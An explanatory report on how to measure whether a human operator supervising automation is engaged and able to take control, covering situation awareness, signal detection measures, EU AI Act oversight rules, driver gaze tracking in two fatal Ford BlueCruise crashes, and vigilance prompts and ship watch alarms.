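# Measuring whether a human operator is engaged and able to take control

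## What an engagement measure has to show

Power plants, aircraft, partly automated cars and a growing number of AI systems have a human operator who is supposed to notice when the automation goes wrong and take control. The operator's job title may be driver, controller, guard or reviewer. Laws, company policies and safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough to run) rely on the operator as a safeguard, so someone eventually has to find out whether that safeguard works. That depends on whether the operator is engaged, meaning that she follows the situation well enough to notice trouble, understand it and act in time. Nobody can observe engagement directly, so an assessor has to measure a proxy for it, such as the direction of the operator's gaze or the time she takes to answer a prompt.

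In a hypothetical case, an operator is awake at three in the morning in the control room of a chemical plant. Every ten minutes a lamp lights on her console and she presses a button to acknowledge it. The system logs each press, and she has not missed one. Meanwhile, a heat exchanger that cools one of the reactors is slowly clogging. The automatic controller has compensated by opening the cooling-water valve from 55% at eleven o'clock to 92% now, so the reactor temperature on the main display has not changed all night. If the shift manager rang and asked what the plant was doing, she could not say.

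### Presence, attention, situation awareness and takeover

The button log shows that the operator is at her post and responding, but not whether she is paying attention to the plant. Even attention would be little evidence that she is engaged and able to take control, since she could look at the temperature display every two minutes and find it normal every time.

Situation awareness is a stronger condition. Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) gives the standard account, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what matters, which in the control room means noticing that the valve stands at 92%. Level 2 is understanding what it means, which here is recognizing that a valve that far open at a steady temperature is a sign of failing cooling. Level 3 is predicting what will happen next. The valve has opened 37 points in four hours, so it will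 be fully open shortly before four o'clock, and then the temperature will start to climb. Endsley treats attention and working memory as the critical limits on how much an operator can take in and interpret. Attention is therefore necessary for awareness but not sufficient, and drivers have hit an object they were watching. A test can also stop at too low a level. An operator who reads "92%" off the screen when asked passes at level 1 but may not know that anything is wrong.

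An engagement measure also has to show that the operator can take over, meaning resume control from the automated system. Our operator might understand everything about the valve and still be unable to help. She may have last run the reactor by hand two years ago, she may need a sleeping manager's approval to cut the feed, or the job may take twenty minutes when she has ten. Takeover requires ability, authority and time, and a test of knowledge will not show whether one of them is missing.

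Work in philosophy and law makes a similar division. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person overseeing an AI system is effective only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. Physical presence is not one of the conditions. Causal power corresponds to takeover and epistemic access to situation awareness, while self-control includes the capacity to keep paying attention. The paper rules out what it calls pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work.

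Their last condition, wanting to do the job properly, is the difficult one to measure. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had twenty minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Many went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Frustrated people may keep checking while caring less and less about what they check. No instrument can measure intentions directly, so an assessor will see poor motivation only through its effects, such as missed errors or late action.

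### Why supervising reliable automation erodes engagement

A trained operator can lose the skill to take control while monitoring an automated system. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching the automation and stepping in when it breaks down. Stepping in takes skill, and manual skill decays without use. An operator who was once expert but has spent years monitoring may handle the process like a beginner, overcorrecting and setting it into oscillation. She will also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from her own correction.

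Knowledge of the current situation decays even faster. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has been sitting passively beside an automated process has no such feel for it, so when she must act quickly she acts on minimum information. Citing the vigilance experiments of the time, Bainbridge said that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. She also noted that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, as in our invented plant, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control.

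Complacency is the tendency to check automation less because it has been working well. Being "out of the loop" is a broader condition in which an operator who no longer takes part in control is less able to resume it. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested this with a navigation task partly automated by an expert system (a program that applies coded expert rules). When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from active to passive processing of information, and that how much they lost depended heavily on how much control they kept.

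The same worry now applies to AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions and occasionally ask a user for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is much the same mechanism that Bainbridge described. The 2026 paper is a position paper that draws on other people's studies.

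The timing of an assessment matters because an operator's awareness and skill decay over a quiet year, even if she is still present. A test in her first week, or just after a run of faults has put everyone on guard, will probably overestimate how well she could take control after a long quiet period. Better automation makes these periods longer, so a record of her presence becomes a weaker indicator of what she could do at the end of one.

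### What makes a proxy good

A useful proxy for engagement helps an assessor predict, from readings taken before an event, how well the operator will handle it. If the plant's safety team compared a year of button logs with how operators handled that year's real upsets, they would find near-perfect pressing before both the good responses and the bad ones, so the logs would not help predict performance. Agreement between two proxies is much weaker evidence that either is useful, since both may measure only wakefulness.

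Upsets are rare, so researchers often check instead whether a proxy separates engaged operators from disengaged ones, for example by comparing people who are running a process with people whom the experimenter has distracted. A proxy can pass this check by detecting only obvious differences, such as whether an operator is alert or asleep. It is harder to detect that an operator is awake but has lost track of what the process is doing.

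The assessor needs to measure the operator's performance, usually by how well she detects problems. The hit rate is the share of real or planted problems that she detects. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that she wrongly flags. Suppose four reviewers each see the same 200 automated decisions, 20 with an error and 180 without.

| Reviewer | Errors flagged (of 20) | Sound decisions flagged (of 180) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Decisions judged correctly |
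|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each case | 15 | 9 | 75% | 5% | 93% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Flags everything | 20 | 180 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 90 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The reviewer who approves everything judges 90% of the decisions correctly, and the one who reads them judges 93% correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly worthless as a sign of engagement when errors are rare. The hit rate alone is no better, because the reviewer who flags everything scores highest on it. A useful measure compares the hit rate with the false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with such judgements, expresses the gap between them as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. For the careful reviewer, d′ is 0.67 − (−1.64), or about 2.3, and for the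 coin-tosser it is zero. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z and need a small correction first. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task. Small samples make these rates imprecise. For example, fifteen hits out of twenty are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from roughly 53% to 89%.

The same two rates apply to the proxy itself. Suppose a camera-based monitor assesses 1,000 ten-minute stretches of work, and in 50 of them the operator has lost track of the situation. The monitor flags 40 of those 50, a hit rate of 80%, and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Fewer than a third of its 135 flags are correct. Supervisors who learn this from experience may well stop responding to flags.

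A good proxy also interferes with the work as little as possible. Asking the operator about the cooling valve makes her look at it, so the question partly creates the awareness it is meant to measure. A prompt during a process upset also takes up seconds she needs. Bainbridge made a related point about a popular cure for wandering attention, giving the operator more events to respond to. She wrote that artificially raising the rate of computer failures would be a mistake because the operator would stop trusting the system.

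Finally, a proxy should be hard to game, meaning hard to satisfy without the quality it is meant to show. Gaming can be deliberate, as when an operator who wants to read a novel on shift learns which signs of activity the monitor registers and supplies them. It can also be habit. After thousands of presses, an operator presses the button automatically when the lamp lights, and would sincerely say that she is paying attention. Plants used to make operators log instrument readings to force them to look, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are".

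The two problems need different remedies. Tamper detection and disciplinary rules may deter an operator who reads a novel on duty, but they don't stop operators from responding out of habit. More frequent prompts can make this worse, because habit grows with repetition. Habitual responses fail only when the correct response depends on the state of the plant, so that operators have to look before they answer. Such measures tend to interrupt the work more than a button or a camera does, and nobody has found a proxy for engagement that is both effortless and hard to satisfy by rote.

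### What the rules require

Legislators have mostly left this problem to others. Langer, Lazar and Baum note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions, but in less specific terms than the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 of that act requires "high-risk" systems, including those for certain uses in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must supply the system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine recommends.

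That list covers much of situation awareness and takeover but includes no measure of them, such as a hit rate, a response time or a test. The duty is to enable oversight, and a provider could argue that it has done so without showing that any overseer ever caught an error. The article's only number is in its rule for remote biometric identification, which requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The rule doesn't specify how closely either person must look. A companion provision, the European Commission's *Article 26* as adopted in 2024, obliges the organisation using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it also includes no measure of engagement.

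This year's revision of the act did not change the wording of Article 14. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, current to 27 July 2026, shows no marked amendment. The revision did change the dates. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products under Annex I. The revision also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, where some of the act's obligations no longer apply to it directly, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone, and organisations have a year or more to decide how they will show compliance.

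Langer and colleagues see two ways to do that. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained, has been told about automation bias and has a stop button. Or the organisation could run a study in which overseers monitor the system for a set period, and count how often they detect bad outputs and intervene correctly. The checklist is easy to apply, but our control-room operator would pass it. The study produces real evidence, but it takes time and expertise, and its results may not carry over to another setting or to the next version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with testing where the checklist leaves doubt, and warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

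Researchers have been more willing than legislators to define successful oversight. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to sufficiently reduce its risks in a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An overseer can reduce harm by taking over when the system fails, by detecting its errors, or by correcting bad outputs while leaving good ones alone. The last is the most demanding, and at its best the person and system together do better than either would alone.

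Reduced harm is the right standard for oversight as a whole, but it is nearly useless for judging a particular operator in a given month. A plant with one serious upset in five years gives the assessor almost nothing to count, and even the invented plant had a spotless record until three in the morning. Detection and takeover are easier to observe because an assessor can stage events that require them, but between those events the assessor has only proxies.

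## Tracking where the operator looks

Gaze is an attractive proxy for engagement mainly because a camera can record where an operator looks for a whole shift without interrupting her work. In the invented chemical plant, the button log did not show that the operator had stopped checking the cooling valve, but an eye tracker could have shown that she had not looked at the valve reading since one o'clock.

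Gaze is less informative when the operator does look, because people can rest their eyes on a display without taking it in. A monitor also needs a rule for converting thousands of eye positions into a label such as "attentive" or "distracted". Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved cars with a driver monitoring system, which judges a driver's attention from a camera, steering-wheel sensors or both. Neither driver braked or steered, and neither got an alert in the last five seconds. The crashes exposed a bad rule in one case and a limit of the camera in the other.

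### From camera image to alert

A camera-based tracker usually works like this:

1. The camera photographs the operator's face many times a second, normally under infrared light, which people cannot see and which works at night.
2. Software finds landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and calculates from them where the head is and which way it points.
3. The software then finds the pupils. Many trackers also find the small reflection of the infrared lamp on the surface of each eye. When the eye turns, the pupil shifts relative to that reflection, and the size of the shift gives the eye's angle.
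4. Head position and eye angle together give a line of sight. The software extends this line until it meets a surface in a stored map of the cabin or control room.
5. The software assigns that point to a zone, such as the windscreen or a particular display, and a timer measures how long the gaze stays there or stays away.

Tracking the eyes matters as much as tracking the head. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for new cars, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) classes a tracker as degraded when it can follow only the head, because it will miss lizard movements. This can happen when the driver wears dark sunglasses. Under the protocol, a system should work for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin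 tones, in light from 1 to 100,000 lux and through clear glasses. It may fail behind very dark lenses, but the car must then notify the driver within ten seconds. Anyone who installs a tracker in a control room should check that it works for all their staff, since a tracker that fails on some faces will produce a misleading record for those people.

Accuracy limits how small a zone can be. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the tracker in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E for *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The tracker's maximum error was 4.1 degrees, which is about 2.6 inches at the distance of the windscreen's lower edge. At 50 metres, the same angle covers roughly 3.6 metres, about the width of a motorway lane, so the tracker can show that a driver is looking out of the windscreen but not reliably which car she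 is looking at. On a control-room screen 80 centimetres away, the error would be nearly 6 centimetres, so a more accurate tracker would be needed to show which of two readings an operator is looking at if they are closer together than that. Laboratory equipment that each user calibrates beforehand can be considerably more accurate.

Ford's zones include the windscreen, the instrument cluster, the centre screen, the front side windows and the footwells, but only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the system shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument cluster, the chime comes three seconds after the visual warning. If the driver still does not look ahead, the system adds a continuous sound and a vibration or similar physical alert, and eventually brakes. The timer resets whenever the system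 detects a forward gaze of at least 0.2 seconds.

### Fixations, saccades and dwell time

Eyes scan a scene in jumps called saccades. Each saccade lasts a few hundredths of a second, during which the viewer takes in almost nothing. Between saccades, the eye holds nearly still for a fixation, typically a fifth to a third of a second, when it picks up detail. Ford's 0.2-second reset is therefore about as long as one short fixation.

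An area of interest is a region the analyst marks out in advance because it contains something relevant, such as the valve reading. Dwell time is how long the gaze stays in that area. Some researchers use the term for a single visit and others for the total over a period, so it helps to check which meaning a report uses. Driving researchers usually call a single visit a glance, which may contain several fixations.

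The result can depend on how the analyst defines the areas of interest. Suppose a tracker records our control-room operator for ten minutes, and she spends nine and a half of them looking at the console but never looks at the valve reading. If the whole console is one area, she scores 95% and looks exemplary. If the valve reading has its own area, the same recording gives it a dwell time of zero. To define the right areas, an analyst has to work out beforehand what the operator needs to see and how often, and an unforeseen fault may still show up outside the marked areas.

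### How well gaze tracks situation awareness

Two literature reviews address this question. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares bodily signals, including eye movements, with direct measures of awareness. *Situational Awareness Assessment of Drivers Boosted by Eye-Tracking Metrics* (Arias-Portela and colleagues, 2024) focuses on driving. The usual eye-tracking measures are the number and length of fixations and the dwell time on relevant areas. These correlate with better awareness in some tasks but not others, and mostly with level 1 of Endsley's scheme, perceiving what matters.

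Gaze records capture perception more directly than comprehension (level 2). An operator has to look at the display to read a valve position of "92%", but recognizing that 92% at a steady temperature means failing cooling requires no particular eye movement. A trainee and a veteran could look at the same two readings in the same order for the same length of time, and only the veteran would be worried. A scan path can still hint at level 2. An operator who looks back and forth between the temperature and the valve several times may well be comparing them, but she may also be checking them by rote.

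Dwell time is ambiguous even at level 1. A long dwell may mean that the operator is studying a reading, can't make sense of it, or is daydreaming. A short one may mean neglect or expertise. A threshold for "enough looking" therefore doesn't carry over from one job to another, and an assessor has to find out what engaged operators do in the particular task before treating a departure from it as a bad sign.

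A more promising approach compares gaze with what the situation required at the time. The software keeps a list of what the operator should know, and for each item it stores the value that was on display when she last looked. If the current value differs from the stored one by more than a set tolerance, the software counts her knowledge of that item as out of date. The share of items that are up to date is a running estimate of her level 1 awareness.

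In the chemical plant, the operator last looked at the valve at one o'clock, when it stood at about 74%. It now stands at 92%, a change larger than the five-point tolerance, so her knowledge of it is out of date. She looked at the temperature two minutes ago and it has not changed, so her knowledge of that is current. She scores 50% on these two items, although a measure of time spent looking at the console would be near its maximum. The score also depends on how much the plant changes. If the valve had stayed still all night, one look at eleven o'clock would have been enough to keep her knowledge of it current.

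Researchers have tried a live comparison of this sort in a cockpit with ten pilots, too few to establish how well such an estimate would hold for other crews or aircraft. The method also depends on a complete list of what matters, and it assumes that the operator read and remembered everything she looked at. It misses anything she learned in other ways, such as from an alarm tone or a colleague's remark. It still makes better use of gaze data than a general timer does, because the score depends on the state of the process as well as on where the operator looks. It is also harder to satisfy by habit, since a routine scan of the wrong displays does not raise the score.

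Nobody can list in advance every object a driver should look at, so driver monitoring systems use a much cruder measure, which is whether the driver is looking at the road and for how long.

### San Antonio: five seconds that counted as attentive

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling at about 75 miles per hour on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. Its driver was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation system, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep supervising. A Honda was stopped in the same lane. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around the Honda, but the Ford hit it without braking, and the Honda's driver died.

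The driver was the only safeguard that could have been expected to work. Ford had designed the cruise control so that above 65 miles per hour it would not slow for stationary vehicles, because it might otherwise brake for signs and bridges. Ford also told the NTSB that it did not expect current automatic emergency braking systems to respond in such conditions.

The monitoring system stored where the driver had looked over the last five seconds. He was following navigation directions to a charging station and kept looking back at the centre screen.

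| Seconds before impact | Driver's gaze | Length of glance | Total time away since the record began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 4.0 s |

Over five seconds, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second, split across three glances. The car travelled about 167 metres in that time, about 134 of them while he was looking at the screen. The system classified him as attentive and not distracted throughout, with medium to high confidence.

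The tracker was still following the driver's eyes. It also stored a photograph from two seconds before impact, in which his head faces forward, turned only slightly to the right. The gaze record puts his eyes on the centre screen at that moment, so this was close to a pure lizard movement, in which the eyes move but the head stays still. A system that tracked only his head might have recorded him as watching the road. Ford's system had better information, because it also tracked his gaze, but it interpreted that information wrongly.

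The driver's account would not have corrected the record. According to Ford's notes of a conversation two weeks later, he said he might have glanced at the screen but had definitely been paying attention to the road.

### The same glances under two rules

Ford's rule triggers an alert when the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarts the count. The longest complete glance at the screen in the record lasted 1.6 seconds, so the timer got less than a third of the way to an alert before it restarted. The timer doesn't add glances together, so a driver who kept up this pattern would never get an alert, despite looking away for 80% of the trip.

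All three of the driver's glances at the screen also met another common standard. In 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, published guidelines for in-car electronics that recommend that no single glance last more than two seconds. NTSB argues that a more accurate sign of disengagement is the pattern over a longer period, which combines how often and how long a driver looks away and back, and cites two 2019 studies of glance behaviour.

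Euro NCAP's rule for repeated glances classifies a driver as distracted if they have looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period. In a version that Euro NCAP (2021) offered as a suitable example, the count restarts only when the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds.

The last five seconds contain 4.0 seconds of looking away, which is not enough on its own. What happened earlier therefore matters, and the record of it is thin. Ford's servers had logged two alerts, at 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each means that the driver had just looked away for at least five unbroken seconds, so at a minimum he was looking away from 34 to 29 seconds before the crash and again from 13 to 8 seconds before it. The result then depends on whether he took a proper look at the road at any point in between or afterwards:

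- **He never looked at the road for two seconds at a stretch.** The two long glances add up to ten seconds and fit inside one 30-second window, so the rule would have classified him as distracted no later than 8 seconds before impact. As the first long glance dropped out of the window, the glances at the screen would have replaced it, and the total would have stayed at ten or above until the crash.
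- **He took a two-second look between the two long glances, but not after the second.** The count restarts, and the second long glance plus the final 4.0 seconds comes to at least 9. One more second of looking away in the unrecorded gap between 8 and 5 seconds before impact would have been enough for a warning. So would a longer second glance, because the log does not show whether that alert came after five seconds away or after eight.
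- **He took a two-second look after the second alert.** The unrecorded gap lasted three seconds, so it leaves room for at most one more second of looking away. The count at impact is therefore between 4.0 and 5.0 seconds, and the rule gives no warning in the final stretch.

The driver's forward glances in the last five seconds were all far too short to restart the count under the two-second rule, while each one restarted Ford's timer. This is an advantage of the cumulative rule, but these data are not enough to tell whether it would have detected his inattention. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 seconds "in the last 30 seconds before the crash", but that figure includes all of the first long glance, most of which came before the 30-second mark. Counting only the time that certainly fell within the 30 seconds gives about ten seconds.

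A warning might not have saved the Honda's driver either. The Ford's driver received one 8 seconds before impact, when he was about 270 metres away, but within three seconds he was looking at the screen again. An alert can make a driver glance at the road without restoring his awareness of it, and if a brief glance is enough to reset the timer, the system will then register him as attentive.

### Philadelphia: the right direction and the wrong object

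Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E on BlueCruise hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and killed both drivers. It was travelling at 72 miles per hour in a work zone with a limit of 45. The system had given an alert 26 seconds before impact, but it recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds, so even the strictest rule about glances would not have flagged the driver during that time.

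The stored photograph shows the driver upright with both eyes open, holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded she was probably using a phone. She was also impaired by alcohol, which Ford had not designed the system to detect, so a better camera might not have prevented the crash.

To test whether the system could have mistaken a look at a phone for a look at the road, investigators seated a man in a stationary Mach-E in the position shown in the photograph. They asked him to look at marked points and at a phone, and noted which zone the system recorded each time. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone present, the system correctly recorded the instrument zone. When he looked at a phone in his line of sight to the road, it recorded the windscreen. Only two of the fifteen readings were of the phone, and the man was three inches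 taller than the driver, but the result makes sense because a tracker of this kind measures the direction of a look, and the phone and the road beyond it lie in the same direction. The camera sat on the steering column facing the driver, so it could not capture what was between her and the windscreen.

In principle, the two eyes also indicate distance, because they turn inward to focus on something close. Their lines of sight meet at an angle of about 6 degrees for an object 60 centimetres away, compared with almost zero for a distant car. That difference is small for a tracker whose error can reach 4.1 degrees. Recognizing the phone in the image is probably easier, if the camera can see it.

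The same confusion can occur at a desk. A tracker that registers a reviewer's eyes on the left half of a monitor does not record whether the window there shows the case under review or a news site. An assessor can fix this by logging what is on the screen along with the gaze, but there is no such log for the view through a windscreen.

### What regulators and rating bodies require

No US rule required Ford to do better, because NHTSA had set no performance standard for driver monitoring when NTSB published its findings in March 2026. NTSB had asked for one in 2020, but NHTSA was still doing research. NTSB has now recommended that NHTSA require monitoring in all new cars capable of partial automation. The equipment would have to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and time its alerts to keep drivers'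 eyes on the road. NTSB made similar recommendations to Ford for its new vehicles, but it cannot order any of these changes.

According to the NTSB, the European Union has required a distraction warning system in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. The system must monitor the driver's gaze and give warnings during both manual driving and partial automation.

Manufacturers must obey the law, but they can ignore rating criteria if they accept a worse score. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published a test protocol in March 2024. It covers how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-like object in the driver's hand, and how well its steering-wheel sensors resist tampering. IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* both rated BlueCruise favourably against other manufacturers'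 systems, so even a comparatively good system had both of these faults.

Euro NCAP has the most detailed requirements. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, and the July 2026 revision that replaced it use the same limits for long and repeated glances.

| | Ford system in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP protocol, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One long glance away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 to 4 s |
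| Repeated short glances | Not added up | Alert after a total of 10 s within 30 s, or an accepted alternative |
| What restarts the count | A forward gaze of 0.2 s | A look long enough to interpret the road fully |
| Phone in the line of sight to the road | Recorded as the windscreen | Tested towards the sides of the windscreen view, but not in the centre |

The two-second reset is missing from this table because neither version includes it for repeated glances. NTSB describes it as a current requirement, but the 2025 protocol uses a two-second figure only for when the car may return its safety systems to normal after a distraction. The manufacturer now declares its own reset time, and Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires the test driver to keep looks at the road shorter than that. A track test run this way can confirm that the system works as declared, but it cannot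 show whether the declared time is too short, so someone has to judge that from the documents.

The gap in the last row matters because of what happened in Philadelphia. The July 2026 protocol awards points for detecting a phone in several positions around the steering wheel and instruments, but it excludes the central area when the phone is held in view of the windscreen. A car could therefore earn full marks for phone detection even if it mistakes looking at a phone directly ahead for looking at the road.

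Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2025) also lets a manufacturer delay the warning for a long glance from 3 seconds to as much as 4.5 while partial automation is on, as long as the stricter timing returns in at least one type of situation that needs the driver's full engagement. This is odd, because drivers tend to pay less attention when automation is on. It also gives a bonus to systems that lock the driver out of partial automation for the rest of the trip after three distractions within half an hour. Systems that sense only the driver's torque on the wheel get no points for hands-on monitoring.

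Some of the requirements make better use of gaze than triggering a warning. A car that earns these points makes its collision warning or emergency braking more sensitive within a second of the driver looking away, so that the system acts at least 0.2 seconds sooner than it would for an attentive driver. The car doesn't have to judge whether the driver is engaged, and a mistake does little harm. The added sensitivity would not have helped in San Antonio, where the car never registered the Honda as a hazard.

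Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) also suggests hit rates of 80% for most kinds of long glance and 60% for repeated glances and phone use, with no more than one false alert in 20 hours of driving. These figures are indicative, not pass marks. Hit rates are measured with people acting out scripted distractions, while false alerts are counted over 60 to 200 hours of ordinary driving, which would produce three to ten false alerts at the suggested limit.

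The definition of a false alert is a bigger problem than the small numbers. The guidance defines it as an alert that does not fit the manufacturer's own definition of distraction. If that definition is looking away from the road for three seconds, an alert after three seconds is correct even if the driver was checking a mirror before changing lanes and knew what was around her. A driver who stares ahead while thinking about work triggers no alert, and this does not count as an error. The figures measure how accurately the system applies its rule, so "80% detection" in a safety case does not mean that the system catches 80% of disengaged drivers.

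### What gaze can rule out and what it cannot confirm

Gaze data is much stronger evidence that an operator is disengaged than that she is engaged. If a reading has changed since she last looked at it, and she could have learned of the change only by looking, she does not know the current value. She therefore lacks level 1 awareness of the reading, as well as any understanding or forecast that depends on it. Similarly, in the San Antonio case, the NTSB judged that the driver's glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds were too short to recognize the Honda as a hazard.

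Even this negative conclusion holds only if the tracker is accurate enough to separate the relevant areas and the operator could not have got the information through sound, touch or peripheral vision. A pilot, for example, can hear an engine change pitch without looking at a gauge. Looking away is also not always a lapse, since drivers need to check their mirrors and operators need to read their procedures. Euro NCAP allows different detection rules for glances that are part of driving.

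Gaze tracking can confirm that an operator looked in the right place, but not that they took in the information, understood it or could act on it. A safety case that reports "eyes on the road for 95% of the time" therefore shows that the operator rarely looked away for long, provided the remaining 5% was not one continuous stretch, but it does not show that the operator was ready to take over.

Operators can also easily satisfy a gaze check out of habit. A driver who has heard the chime a few hundred times may learn to look up just often enough to avoid it. Requiring longer looks makes this harder, but a two-second stare at the road can become automatic too. Comparing gaze with the changing state of the process is more robust, but it still shows only what the operator could have seen. We can tell whether she took in the information only when she has to use it.

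## Timing responses, reviews and approvals

As the control-room operator's perfect button log showed, a record of an operator's responses may be no better evidence of engagement than a record of where she looked, even though she has to do something to answer a prompt or approve a decision. Timed records are still popular because the system produces them automatically and they cost almost nothing to collect. Assessors use them to check replies to periodic prompts, the time a reviewer spends on each case, and how often she approves the system's output or overrides it (refuses or reverses it).

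### How periodic prompts work

A train driver can fall asleep or fall ill with nobody else in the cab. An old safeguard is the dead-man's control, a pedal or handle that the driver has to hold down. If the driver lets go, the train brakes. But the weight of an unconscious driver's leg may keep a pedal down, so many trains also have a vigilance device. If the driver takes no new action for a set period, the device lights a lamp, then sounds a buzzer, and applies the brakes if the driver still doesn't respond. On many trains, any use of the throttle, brake or horn restarts the timer, so a driver busy with the controls rarely gets a prompt.

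A ship's watch alarm works the same way, except that it alerts other people instead of stopping the ship, because a ship can't stop quickly. The officer on watch has to press a reset button at set intervals, and if he doesn't, an alarm sounds throughout the ship.

In a car with partial automation, the usual prompt is a reminder to hold the steering wheel. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence in Tesla's Autopilot in 2021 and 2022. A sensor measured whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the wheel. If not, the screen flashed blue and showed a message asking the driver to do so. After about 15 seconds without a response, the car added a tone, then two tones. Finally it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The driver could stop the sequence at any point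 before the lockout by nudging the wheel, turning a dial on it or pressing a stalk.

The interval between prompts limits how long an incapacitated operator can go undetected. In the invented chemical plant, with a prompt every ten minutes, an operator who collapses just after pressing the button will go unnoticed for ten minutes, plus the time it takes someone to respond to the alarm. The prompt was designed only to limit this delay, which is a real safety benefit and fairly easy to verify.

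### Watch alarms that were off

The log is useless if the watch alarm is off, as it was in three ship accidents in 2025. In May, the container ship NCL Salten ran aground in Norway at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin. The second officer admitted falling asleep while alone on watch (Schuler, 2025, *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home*). Norwegian inspectors later confirmed that the watch alarm had been off (The Maritime Executive, 2025, *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded*).

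Two weeks later the trawler Crystal Stream hit an underwater obstruction in Scotland. Its watch alarm was not operating and was not connected to the autopilot, according to IIMS's *Dangers of lone watchkeeping and fatigue highlighted after loss of prawn trawler* (2026). The skipper was alone on watch and "highly likely fatigued", in the words of MAIB's *Grounding and subsequent loss of the fishing vessel Crystal Stream LH 147* (2026), the official British investigation. A working alarm might well have helped on both ships, because watch alarms are meant to guard against sleep and fatigue.

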